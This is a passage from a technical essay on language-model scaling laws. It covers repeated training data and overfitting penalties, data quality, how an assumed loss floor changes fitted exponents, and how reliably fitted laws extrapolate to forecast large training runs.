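| 4 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 27 | 15 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.27 | 32 | 11 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.20 | 39 | 6 |

By 64 epochs, the apparent exponent has fallen to 0.02, and more passes are nearly worthless.

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Four epochs is best for a model of about 15 billion parameters if the limit applies, and for one of about 27 billion if it doesn't. The advice depends on whether extra parameters or extra epochs lose their value sooner. In the 2023 fit, extra parameters lose value about three times as fast.

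The usual formula, a = β/(α+β), gives the wrong allocation here because its derivation holds β constant, while β shrinks with every pass over the data. Setting β to the flattened exponent of 0.20 gives a = 0.36, which would send most new compute to tokens. But without the limit on parameters, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls, so most new compute should go to the model.

### A faulty baseline behind the 2023 advice

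Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that developers short of data should add epochs slightly faster than parameters. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) traced this advice to the borrowed constants. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Refitting the constants to those runs raised the figure to 99 percent.

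With the new baseline, the constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which in practice removes the limit. The same formula then favoured larger models and fewer epochs. The limit had mostly compensated for the old baseline, which didn't suit the runs.

The 2023 team had, however, also tested its advice directly. At 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs and 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law suggested reached a lower loss. By C = 6ND, that compares roughly ten epochs with seven. Refitting a curve can't undo that comparison. But it is a single pair of runs, and Lovelace and colleagues got the opposite result in all three of their own tests, though with 50 to 100 times less unique text. In one, with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, they trained the model each law favoured:

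| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new | 700M | 10 | 3.02 |
| Effective tokens and parameters | 950M | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2B | 3 | 2.88 |

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Their own law lets repeated tokens count fully toward D and charges for them separately. The simplest version adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

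P · r · N/U

The penalty represents overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. It grows with each extra epoch and with the number of parameters per unique token. On FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, P was 0.023.

If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, four epochs leave five unique tokens per parameter, so the penalty is 0.023 × 3/5, or 0.014 nats. This is close to the gap in the 2023 experiment. With sixteen epochs and the same total, there are only 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, and the penalty rises to 0.28 nats.

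This one constant explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the team's 81 multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-token formula. On the 2023 runs, it explained 94 percent, compared with at most 87 percent for the formula. A version with four constants fitted best, and in that version the damage grew as r^1.7, faster than the number of repeats.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, arrived at nearly the same term by a different method. For each of five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained on fresh text at many budgets and measured how much higher the loss was when text was repeated. The extra loss grew almost in proportion to r·N/U, as its 1.07 power. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text, which cannot happen under an effective-token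 formula. A Chinchilla formula with such a penalty added fitted their runs with a typical error of 3 percent, compared with 13 percent for an effective-token formula.

The size of the penalty also depends on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay, which discourages memorising, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent. The change also raised the fitted floor from 1.84 to 2.05 nats and β from 0.43 to 0.53, so single-epoch runs got worse. With 250 million unique tokens, stronger weight decay helped only above about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs.

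In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned weight decay and the number of epochs separately for each of 20 combinations of model size and amount of unique text. Even then, the additive Chinchilla formula fitted poorly. It implies that cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million unique tokens raises the loss equally for small and large models, but the increase was greater for larger models. A formula that couples the penalties for limited model size and limited data, similar to the coupled fit by Videau and colleagues, predicted the loss at a held-out data budget with about a fifth of the additive formula's error. It needed no penalty for overfitting because the tuning had already chosen the best number of epochs for each run.

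### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Studies seem to disagree on how many times to repeat training data, mostly because they hold different things constant. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion unique tokens and found that the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed near 4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Both results follow from the penalty, since the number of parameters per unique token (N/U) grows with the model in the first experiment and stays nearly constant in the second.

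The common rule of four epochs is a fair guide only when the amount of training text grows with the model. If that amount is fixed, larger models need fewer epochs.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) kept the effective-token formula but let R\* vary. On models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, R\* fell with both model size and unique tokens per parameter, each with an exponent of about −0.4. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give an R\* of about 19 for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. Extrapolating at the same ratio to 70 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the largest model in the fit, gives an R\* of about 0.6, so unlimited repetition would be worth only 60 percent more unique text.

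Chai and Xiong dispute part of this. In their runs, repeated tokens became more valuable as tokens per parameter increased, and the number of epochs at which they were worth half as much as new ones rose from four or five to about ten. Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats by comparing each run with real single-epoch runs of the same model. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted law, which turns a tiny error in the loss into a large error in effective tokens where the curve is flat. When Chai and Xiong inferred the value from their own runs in the same way, the trend disappeared.

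The direct measurement is more convincing, but the training recipes also differed. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, while Chai and Xiong trained without it. All these newer laws are based on models with at most 2 billion parameters, apart from a few test runs with up to 5 billion, so the largest repeated-data runs are still those from 2023.

### When repetition changes only the constant

If every run in a study uses the same number of epochs, effective tokens D′ are a fixed fraction of total tokens D. At four epochs, the 2023 constants give D′ = 0.93D, which raises B by about 2.5 percent and doesn't change β. The fitted exponent gets smaller when the amount of unique text is fixed and larger runs repeat it more often.

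Evidence from outside language fits this. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) studies particle physics networks that classify sprays of particles. It reports the lowest loss that repeated training reached on each dataset before overfitting set in. Repetition left the exponent for dataset size about the same and mainly changed the constant.

Even when data are repeated a fixed number of times, loss can still depart from a power law if larger models tolerate repetition less well. Liu and colleagues built training sets in which 80 percent of the tokens came from the best 5 percent of the source text, so each of those documents appeared about 16 times at every model size. They fitted a power law of loss against compute to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models had a higher loss than the fit predicted.

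### Does cleaner text change the exponent?

Suppose a model learns as much from one token of a clean dataset as from q tokens of a rougher one. Then q enters the formula in the same way as the efficiency of a better optimizer. If q is constant, using the clean dataset therefore changes neither exponent but lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of about q.

In 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is lower for cleaner data. A constant q could explain the lower ratio, but the exponent relating the best model size to compute also differed across the company's three datasets, from 0.45 to 0.58. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.45 doubles the best ratio, while 0.58 cuts it by two-thirds. Data quality can cause such a difference only if q changes with scale, which might happen if larger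 runs use up the best text and have to include worse text. For example, if q halves each time D grows tenfold, a data exponent of 0.35 falls to about 0.25.

Later tests found smaller effects. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several ways of selecting text from two large collections. It found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every method, about half the Chinchilla figure, with no clear trend as compute grew. If better selection were the cause, the ratio should have differed between methods, so the gap probably comes from something the runs had in common, such as the training recipe.

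Lovelace and colleagues repeated their whole study on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that keeps mainly educational pages. The single-epoch fits were:

| Constant | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| α | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| β | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10^19 FLOPs | 9.3 | 8.6 |

At this budget, the ratio is slightly lower for the cleaner text, as DeepSeek's finding would suggest. The allocation exponent a is also lower, by 0.03, which is the opposite of what that finding implies at larger scale. Refits of the DeepMind runs have moved a by more than that, so the difference is weak evidence of a real change. The overfitting constant P changed by only 5 percent.

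The clearest change is in the loss floor, but this may have little to do with the models. If the held-out text comes from the same filtered collection as the training data, the loss can fall simply because educational pages are more predictable. For this reason, Muennighoff and colleagues used 19 language tasks instead of loss to compare models when they changed the type of data.

The 2023 paper notes that, for the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher, the best model has 40 billion parameters when trained on DeepMind's own web text and 73 billion when trained on C4. Most of this apparent dataset effect was a fitting error. The 40 billion figure comes from the parametric fit that stopped too early, and the corrected fit also gives about 73 billion for nearly the same budget.

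### Mixed and synthetic text

Mixing in other sources is one way to avoid repeating the best one. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a training set with Python code and saw no drop in performance on their language tasks. Some sources tolerate repetition better than others. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model on one source at a time, the loss on code after 16 epochs was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not begun to rise. Code is already more repetitive, and across seven sources, repetition did more harm when the text was more predictable.

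The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same tokens the same number of times, but replayed each portion of the data several times in a row instead of spacing the repeats across epochs. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Two studies with the same N, U and D can therefore get different curves.

For mixtures of good and poor text, Liu and colleagues replaced compute in the scaling law with a measure of accumulated information. Each quality level's contribution depends on its number of unique tokens and a fitted density, and levels off as the text repeats. Fitted to 27 runs, the law predicted the loss of models up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15 percent. Their "loss" is an average they calculated from accuracy on five tests, so its exponent of 0.044 isn't comparable with the Chinchilla values. For a model of 2.5 billion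 parameters, the best recipe they found drew half its tokens from the top 5 percent of the text and nearly all the rest from the next 15 percent, which repeated the very best documents about ten times each.

Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing documents. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce up to 16 paraphrases of each document, and fitted the same formula to the results. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrases worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. The value of paraphrases fell faster with model size than the value of repeats, with exponents of −1.3 and −0.4 respectively. That would make synthetic text nearly useless for large models, but the study tested only one small paraphrasing model, and large models might still learn from text written by a stronger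 one.

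## Why does the assumed floor on the loss matter so much?

When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law, the floor E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, and γ, the exponent for the reducible loss, rose from 0.155 to 0.178. Under the refitted law, a well-allocated run with Chinchilla's compute ends only about 0.16 nats above the floor. The 0.13-nat change in E is small compared with a total loss of 2 or 3 but nearly as large as that gap, so a modest error in E causes a large error in γ.

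### Why the loss can't reach zero

After the words "the train leaves at", many times of day are plausible, and the earlier text may not settle which one follows. The best possible predictor would give each continuation its true probability. Its average loss would equal the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Any other model's average loss is the entropy plus a non-negative penalty for the gap between its probabilities and the true ones.

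Nobody knows what that entropy is. Claude Shannon estimated it by asking people to guess the next character of a passage, and he thought the unpredictability per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the test with four language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest contexts, and only poetry seemed to level off. A model's loss can never be lower than the entropy, so these measurements give only an upper bound on it.

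The fitted E is the loss that the formula gives for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, with the rest of the set-up unchanged, so it need not equal the entropy. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers with two to four layers and short contexts on FineWeb-Edu, and estimated a floor of 3.18 nats. Lovelace and colleagues got 1.69 on the same collection. A difference in tokenizers could explain some of that gap, but text must also be harder to predict for small networks that are given only a few dozen words at a time.

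Researchers therefore infer E from how the curve bends. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the hardest constant to identify, because the model, the data and the amount of training must all be large at once, and such runs are the most expensive.

### What a fit without a floor measures

Suppose that the loss of well-allocated runs follows

L = E + k·C^(−γ)

Differentiating gives dL/dC = −γ·k·C^(−γ−1). The slope on a log-log plot is (C/L)·dL/dC, and k·C^(−γ) is the same as L − E, so the steepness of the curve at any point is

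γ · (L − E)/L

A researcher who fits a straight line to the total loss measures an exponent equal to γ times the share of the loss above the floor. That share shrinks as models improve, so the measured exponent shrinks too, even though γ stays constant. The table shows this calculation with the refitted constants, γ = 0.178 and E = 1.817.

| Loss (nats) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Share of loss above the floor | Slope on a log-log plot |
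|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 7 × 10^18 | 39% | 0.070 |
| 2.67 | 4 × 10^19 | 32% | 0.057 |
| 2.20 | 4 × 10^21 | 17% | 0.031 |
| 2.00 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9% | 0.016 |

Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect in six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. When they fitted loss against model size, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They warn that this omission can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, and they expect it also affected an exponent of 0.07 that a team including several of the Kaplan authors published in 2020.

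### Kaplan's 0.057 against 0.178

The slope in the second row of the table is the one Kaplan and colleagues reported for total loss against compute at a fixed batch size. The losses are also close, since at 4 × 10^19 FLOPs their power law gives 2.68 and the refitted curve with a floor gives 2.67. Some of this agreement is luck, because the two studies used different text and counted compute differently.

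The two laws then separate. With a thousand times more compute, the straight line gives a loss of 1.80, which is below the floor, and the curve gives 2.07. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, made the same comparison with the original Chinchilla constants and also found that the two laws agree over a limited range and then diverge.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line had to bend, because language has some entropy, but they saw no sign of a bend in their runs. Their laws for compute and for data cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats, which they conjectured might be a rough estimate of the entropy per token. That is close to the floors that later studies fitted. But Kaplan and colleagues called the numbers highly uncertain, and the position of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

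Leaving out the floor can't by itself explain the exponent of 0.057. The 2020 runs covered losses from about 6 to below 3, and over that range the slope of the refitted curve would fall from 0.12 to less than 0.07. Kaplan and colleagues should have seen that bend, but they saw a straight line.

Pearce and Song attribute the straightness to the uncounted embeddings and small models that also distorted the allocation exponent. At the small end of the range, a tenfold increase in counted compute is a much smaller increase in real compute, so the loss falls less, which flattens the curve where it would otherwise be steepest. They fitted a power law with no floor to the same simulated runs that had reproduced Kaplan's allocation exponent, and got a loss exponent of 0.069 with the refitted constants and 0.066 with the original ones. With compute counted this way, the floorless law fit the simulated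 points well, which they suspect is why the 2020 team chose it.

The simulation accounts for most of the difference between 0.178 and 0.057. The rest may come from differences in text, tokenizer or training recipe, which the simulation leaves out.

### How the floor and the exponent trade off

Including a floor brings a different problem, because the fit then has to work out how much of the loss is floor. If the fit puts the floor too high by an amount δ, the reducible loss appears to fall with a slope of

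γ · (L − E)/(L − E − δ)

Assuming a higher floor always gives a larger exponent. At a loss of 2.67, a floor that is 0.05 nats too high raises the exponent from 0.178 to 0.19. At a loss of 2.0, the same error raises it to 0.24, and a floor 0.05 nats too low reduces it to 0.14. The exponent is most sensitive to the assumed floor for large, low-loss runs, which are the most useful for forecasting.

The table compares published fits to the DeepMind runs. Its last column gives 2^(1/γ), the factor by which compute must increase to halve the reducible loss.

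| Fit to the DeepMind runs | E | γ | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49× |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.83 | 0.181 | 46× |
| Czech and colleagues, squared errors | 1.91 | 0.199 | 33× |

Nearly all of the change is in the data exponent β, which rises from 0.28 to 0.46 down the table, so the allocation exponent rises too. IsoFLOP curves avoid this problem because adding a constant to every loss doesn't change which model size has the lowest loss.

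The trade-off is worse when other parameters can bend the curve. In the coupled formula of Videau and colleagues, the outer power k also controls how quickly the curve flattens. On the Farseer runs, the additive Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.45 nats and the coupled formula gave 0.03. On SK-Grid, the floors were 1.75 and 1.14. Videau and colleagues don't take the 0.03 floor to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is constant and how much is still slowly shrinking.

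Fits outside language have the same problem. *Predict before you train* (2026), which studied models for particle physics, found that the floor could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in fit quality, because the data exponent shifted to compensate. The best fit put the floor at the lowest value the search allowed, even though the task's true floor was certainly above zero.

A fit can just as easily show a floor that doesn't exist. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) fitted the usual power law with a floor to simulated error curves that had none. The fit attributed from 1 to 98 percent of the error to a floor, depending on the shape of the curve. The median share in Ignatov's 117 published curves, which plot the error of AI systems against resources such as compute and model size, was 96 percent, and some of the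 floorless simulations gave the same figure. Ignatov compares the problem to a medical trial that ends too early to separate cured patients from those who will relapse later.

A comparison between two systems can still be reliable when the floor is uncertain, if both systems share it. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared two designs for models that handle images and text. Moving the shared floor by 10 percent in either direction left the gap between the designs' exponents at 0.077 to 0.078. The individual exponents were more sensitive to the floor, as was any extrapolated point where one design overtakes the other.

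### How expensive is halving the loss?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the scaling law without a floor to argue that language models improve impressively over time but very poorly relative to the resources spent on them. The essay defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With a loss exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute. Ord adds that the Chinchilla results make matters worse, if anything, because their curve bends away from a power law.

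The exponent of 0.050 is the batch-adjusted value that the 2020 study recommended for predictions. The arithmetic is right, since 1/0.050 is 20 and 2^20 is 1.05 million. But small changes in the exponent change the result a lot, because the calculation divides by a small number. The fixed-batch value of 0.057 gives about 190,000, and Pearce and Song's simulated 0.069 gives about 23,000.

With a floor, the cost of halving the total loss depends on the starting point:

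| Halving the total loss | Power law, exponent 0.050 | Refitted law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 3 | 1 million × | 1,200 × |
| From 4 to 2 | 1 million × | 1.1 million × |
| From 3.6 to 1.8 | 1 million × | Impossible |

Ord's claim that the Chinchilla curve is worse therefore holds for models already near the floor, but not for the essay's example of reducing the loss from 6 to 3. The figure of 1,200 is rough because a loss of 6 is far above the range the law was meant to describe.

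The million-fold figure shows that no practical amount of compute will make the total loss collapse. It is much less informative about how much a model learns as compute grows, because the total includes a part that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment in which random tokens are appended to every training text. The loss would rise by a constant, but what the models had learned would be unchanged. Adding one nat of such noise to the refitted curve at a loss of 2.67 would cut the measured slope from 0.057 to 0.041, and halving the loss would appear to take far more compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance might reflect a large improvement in quality.

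Ratios of total loss are also an odd way to measure improvement, because the loss is a logarithm. When the loss halves from 6 to 3 nats, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 0.25 percent to 5 percent, a factor of 20.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute, whatever the starting loss. Measured by reducible loss, the compute required grows as the 5.6th power of the improvement instead of the 20th. That is still steep, so the essay's general point stands.

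However, the figure of 49 depends on a floor that nobody has observed. Different fits to the DeepMind runs give values from 33 to 88. On the Farseer runs, the additive formula gives about 230 and the coupled formula about 15,000. The coupled figure is so large because that fit puts the floor near zero, which means nearly all of the loss counts as reducible and the comparison is again close to Ord's. A lower estimate of the floor makes progress look slower and leaves more room for improvement.

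Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was a perceptible leap. Under the refitted law, if compute is allocated well each time, going from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOPs to GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 lowers the total loss by only 5 percent, from 1.99 to 1.90 nats, but removes more than half of the reducible loss.

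## How far beyond its data can a fit be trusted?

The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from a law fitted to DeepMind's test runs. The IsoFLOP experiments among those runs used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much compute, and GPT-4 more than 6,000 times as much.

Reading a loss off the curve between two test runs is interpolation. The runs on either side constrain the curve, so almost any smooth formula that fits them gives nearly the same answer. Extending the curve past the largest run is extrapolation. No run constrains the curve there, so the answer depends on the shape of the formula. Scaling laws are used mainly for extrapolation. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the small models and the planned larger model usually have to share an architecture and a source of training data.

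### The usual gap

The table compares three sets of IsoFLOP runs with the large run that followed each of them.

| Test runs | Number of runs | Compute of the test runs (FLOPs) | Compute of the large run (FLOPs) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, for Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 200× |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,800× |
| Marin, for Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | 10^23 | 275× |

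Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford University, and Delphi is its first suite of models for studying scaling. Extrapolating this far means the tests need relatively little compute. Even if all 81 Delphi test runs had had the largest test budget, together they would have used less than a third of the final run's compute.

The gap in compute between DeepMind's test runs and Chinchilla overstates how far the Chinchilla formula has to be extrapolated. The largest test models had over 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs processed 500 billion tokens. Chinchilla had about four times as many parameters and saw about three times as much text. The formula has separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so each has to hold for only a three- or fourfold increase, although compute rises 200-fold. This reasoning is valid only if the penalties add without interacting.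 The test runs combined large models with little text and small models with a lot of it, but none came close to Chinchilla's combination of size and data. Videau and colleagues found signs that the penalties interact, and an interaction would show up most where the model and the amount of text are both large.

### Equally good fits that disagree

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much predictions can differ between fits that match the same test runs. They used the three sets of runs above and a fourth from Apple, with 149 runs of up to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. For each set, they fitted the Chinchilla formula with a close copy of the 2022 procedure, starting the solver from 3,125 combinations of constants. They then looked for other combinations that matched the runs at least as well as the solver's result, and kept the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's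 compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

The two extremes' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. A researcher who saw only the test runs would have had no reason to prefer either extreme.

Two published scaling laws for the DeepMind runs make almost the same predictions in the middle of the tested range, but they disagree more the further they are taken from it. One uses the original 2022 constants and the other uses the 2024 refit, and both assume the best split between model size and data. The laws don't fit the runs equally well, because the solver used for the original fit stopped too early.

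| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit | Difference in loss | Difference in compute for the refit's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.3% | 1.1× |
| 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 2.4× |
| 10^25 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 3.8% | 14× |
| 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 4.5% | 50× |

The refit has a higher loss floor and a larger exponent, and within the tested range these two differences nearly cancel. Beyond that range, the floor makes up more of the remaining loss, so the differences no longer cancel.

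### Proving that a fit is the best one

Some of the 14- to 146-fold range comes from the solver's failure to find the best fit. If the solver stops at a mediocre combination of constants, more combinations will match the runs at least as well, and they will vary more widely, than if it had found the best one. To separate this effect from real ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed to know the lowest fitting error any combination could reach. Running the solver from more starting points can't establish that minimum, because a better combination might always lie between them.

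They used a technique called branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of constants at once. It starts with one box containing every combination under consideration, with a lower and an upper limit for each constant, and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each training run, calculate the lowest and highest loss that any combination in the box could predict.
2. Compare that range with the loss the run actually reached. If the actual loss is outside the range, every combination in the box must miss by at least the distance to the nearer end.
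3. Turn these unavoidable misses into a fitting error. No combination in the box can have a lower one.
4. If this minimum is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, discard the box.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its widest side and repeat with both halves, always working on the box with the lowest minimum.

The search ends when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest minimum among the remaining boxes.

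In an invented example, a box allows floors from 1.7 to 1.9 nats and combined penalties from 1.0 to 1.2 nats for the smallest run. Every combination in the box then predicts a loss between 2.7 and 3.1 nats for that run. If the run finished at 3.3 nats, every combination is wrong by at least 0.2 nats, and the search can calculate this from the ranges alone.

The first step is easy only because Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the formula. In the usual version, raising A raises the predicted loss and raising α lowers it, which makes the extremes harder to find. They replaced A with the penalty at the smallest tested model size, and α with e^(−α), the factor that multiplies the penalty each time the model grows by a factor of e. They did the same for data. Raising any of the new constants never lowers the prediction for any run, so the box's lower limits give the lowest predictions and its upper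 limits give the highest.

This search produced the figures of 2 to 180 percent for how far the standard procedure's fitting error exceeds the lowest possible. Even the largest of these gaps is small in absolute terms, because the errors themselves are tiny. In all four cases the gap to the best fit was less than 10^−5 on the scoring rule, which corresponds to an average extra miss of no more than about 1 percent of the loss. Starting from more points usually improved the fit and narrowed the range of extrapolations, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 starting points happened to find a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

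The same idea can find the highest and lowest predictions that any near-best fit makes for a planned run. With a three-constant law, this takes under a minute for each limit. With the five-constant Chinchilla formula, the search took too much computation at the tolerance Mlodozeniec and Frei needed, so the 14- and 146-fold figures come from an ordinary solver that looked for the extremes and may have missed wider ones. On the other hand, they judged which fits were near-best by comparison with a standard fit that wasn't the best available. A better fit would set a stricter standard, which fewer combinations of constants would meet. The figures describe the uncertainty of the procedure most teams use, and the uncertainty from the data alone may be somewhat smaller.

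Near-perfect fits to the same data can also give very different extrapolations. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, with 2 percent noise, and fitted a law with three constants: a floor, a multiplier and an exponent for compute. Two fits had errors within 0.12 percent of each other. From their search, the researchers could prove that the better fit's error was within 0.02 percent of the lowest possible. Extrapolated to 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

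This example was designed to be ambiguous. The curve behind the data has no floor, and its exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs. The fits within 1 percent of the best give losses between 0.12 and 0.24 at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045, well below that range. The fitted law can't change its exponent partway along, so it can reproduce the flatter part of the curve only with a floor, which then keeps its predictions too high. A range of equally good fits covers the uncertainty about the constants, but not the uncertainty about whether the formula has the right shape.

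### The record of actual predictions

Against all this, developers have repeatedly predicted the loss of large runs and come close.

Before GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI forecast its final loss by fitting a power law to models trained by the same method with at most a thousandth of the compute. It measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve. OpenAI published a graph without a numerical error, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the forecast missed by 0.1 percent or 1 percent. It also published the graph only in 2023, after the run had succeeded.

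A 2024 study fitted scaling laws meant to cover over-training, in which a model sees far more text than the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers over-train because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The researchers trained 104 models, ranging from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text from three sources. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter, and of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at the compute-optimal ratio, in each case from experiments that used 300 times less compute. They concluded that loss scales reliably with both over-training and model size.

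Meta's extrapolation for Llama 3 covered the largest gap in the table above. Meta used its IsoFLOP runs to choose a model of about 400 billion parameters, and fitted a second law to forecast how well the finished model would do on a reasoning test. It reported that this forecast, which extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude, was only slightly too low. The choice of size is harder to judge, because nobody built the model of more than 600 billion parameters implied by the parametric fit of Czech and colleagues.

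The best-documented predictions are Marin's, because the team publishes each forecast before the run ends. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one Delphi model, the team used a scaling law fitted to runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the result, or about 0.004 nats at a loss of about 2 nats.

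Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, so their compute depends on the number of active parameters. For the first large one, with 129 billion parameters and 16 billion active, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) forecast a final loss of 2.252. The model finished with a lower loss, within 1 percent of the forecast (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), so between about 2.23 and 2.25. A second model, with 67 billion parameters and 2 billion active, was trained on 10 trillion tokens and also finished within 1 percent of its target (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

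The project's largest run has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and uses 18 trillion training tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. Its forecast again rests on runs 300 times smaller. In early September 2026, about two weeks after the start, Hall wrote that the loss was matching the predictions, and pretraining finished on 5 November. This forecast is a weaker test than the one for Delphi. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, calls it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during the run. Only a worse result would contradict a lower bound, although a much better one would also mean that the scaling law was wrong.

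These forecasts are good evidence only for runs whose recipes stay close to those in the test runs. Every team kept its recipe close, and Marin did so deliberately. Dial writes that a preregistered forecast only means something if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably, and that a design far from the earlier runs would have needed a larger advantage to justify giving up the evidence of stability. The record therefore covers the runs that were easiest to predict, and it leaves out missed forecasts that nobody published.

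The best-known failure is the 2020 scaling law. It fit its own test runs very well, but the model size calculated from it lost in DeepMind's head-to-head test.

### How both can be true

The Delphi runs provide evidence both for and against trusting a fit far beyond its data. Marin used them to forecast a loss to within 0.2 percent at about 300 times their compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei found at least a 14-fold disagreement at the same distance on four sets of runs, including Delphi.

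This is largely because the curve is nearly flat at that scale. On the refitted Chinchilla curve at 10^23 FLOPs, the loss is 2.03 nats and the slope on a log-log plot is only 0.019. A 1 percent change in compute therefore changes the loss by about 0.02 percent, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

| Difference in loss at 10^23 FLOPs | If the loss is higher, the run needed | If the loss is lower, the run needed |
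|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.1× less compute | 1.1× more compute |
| 1% | 1.7× less | 1.7× more |
| 2% | 2.7× less | 3.3× more |
| 5% | 9× less | 37× more |

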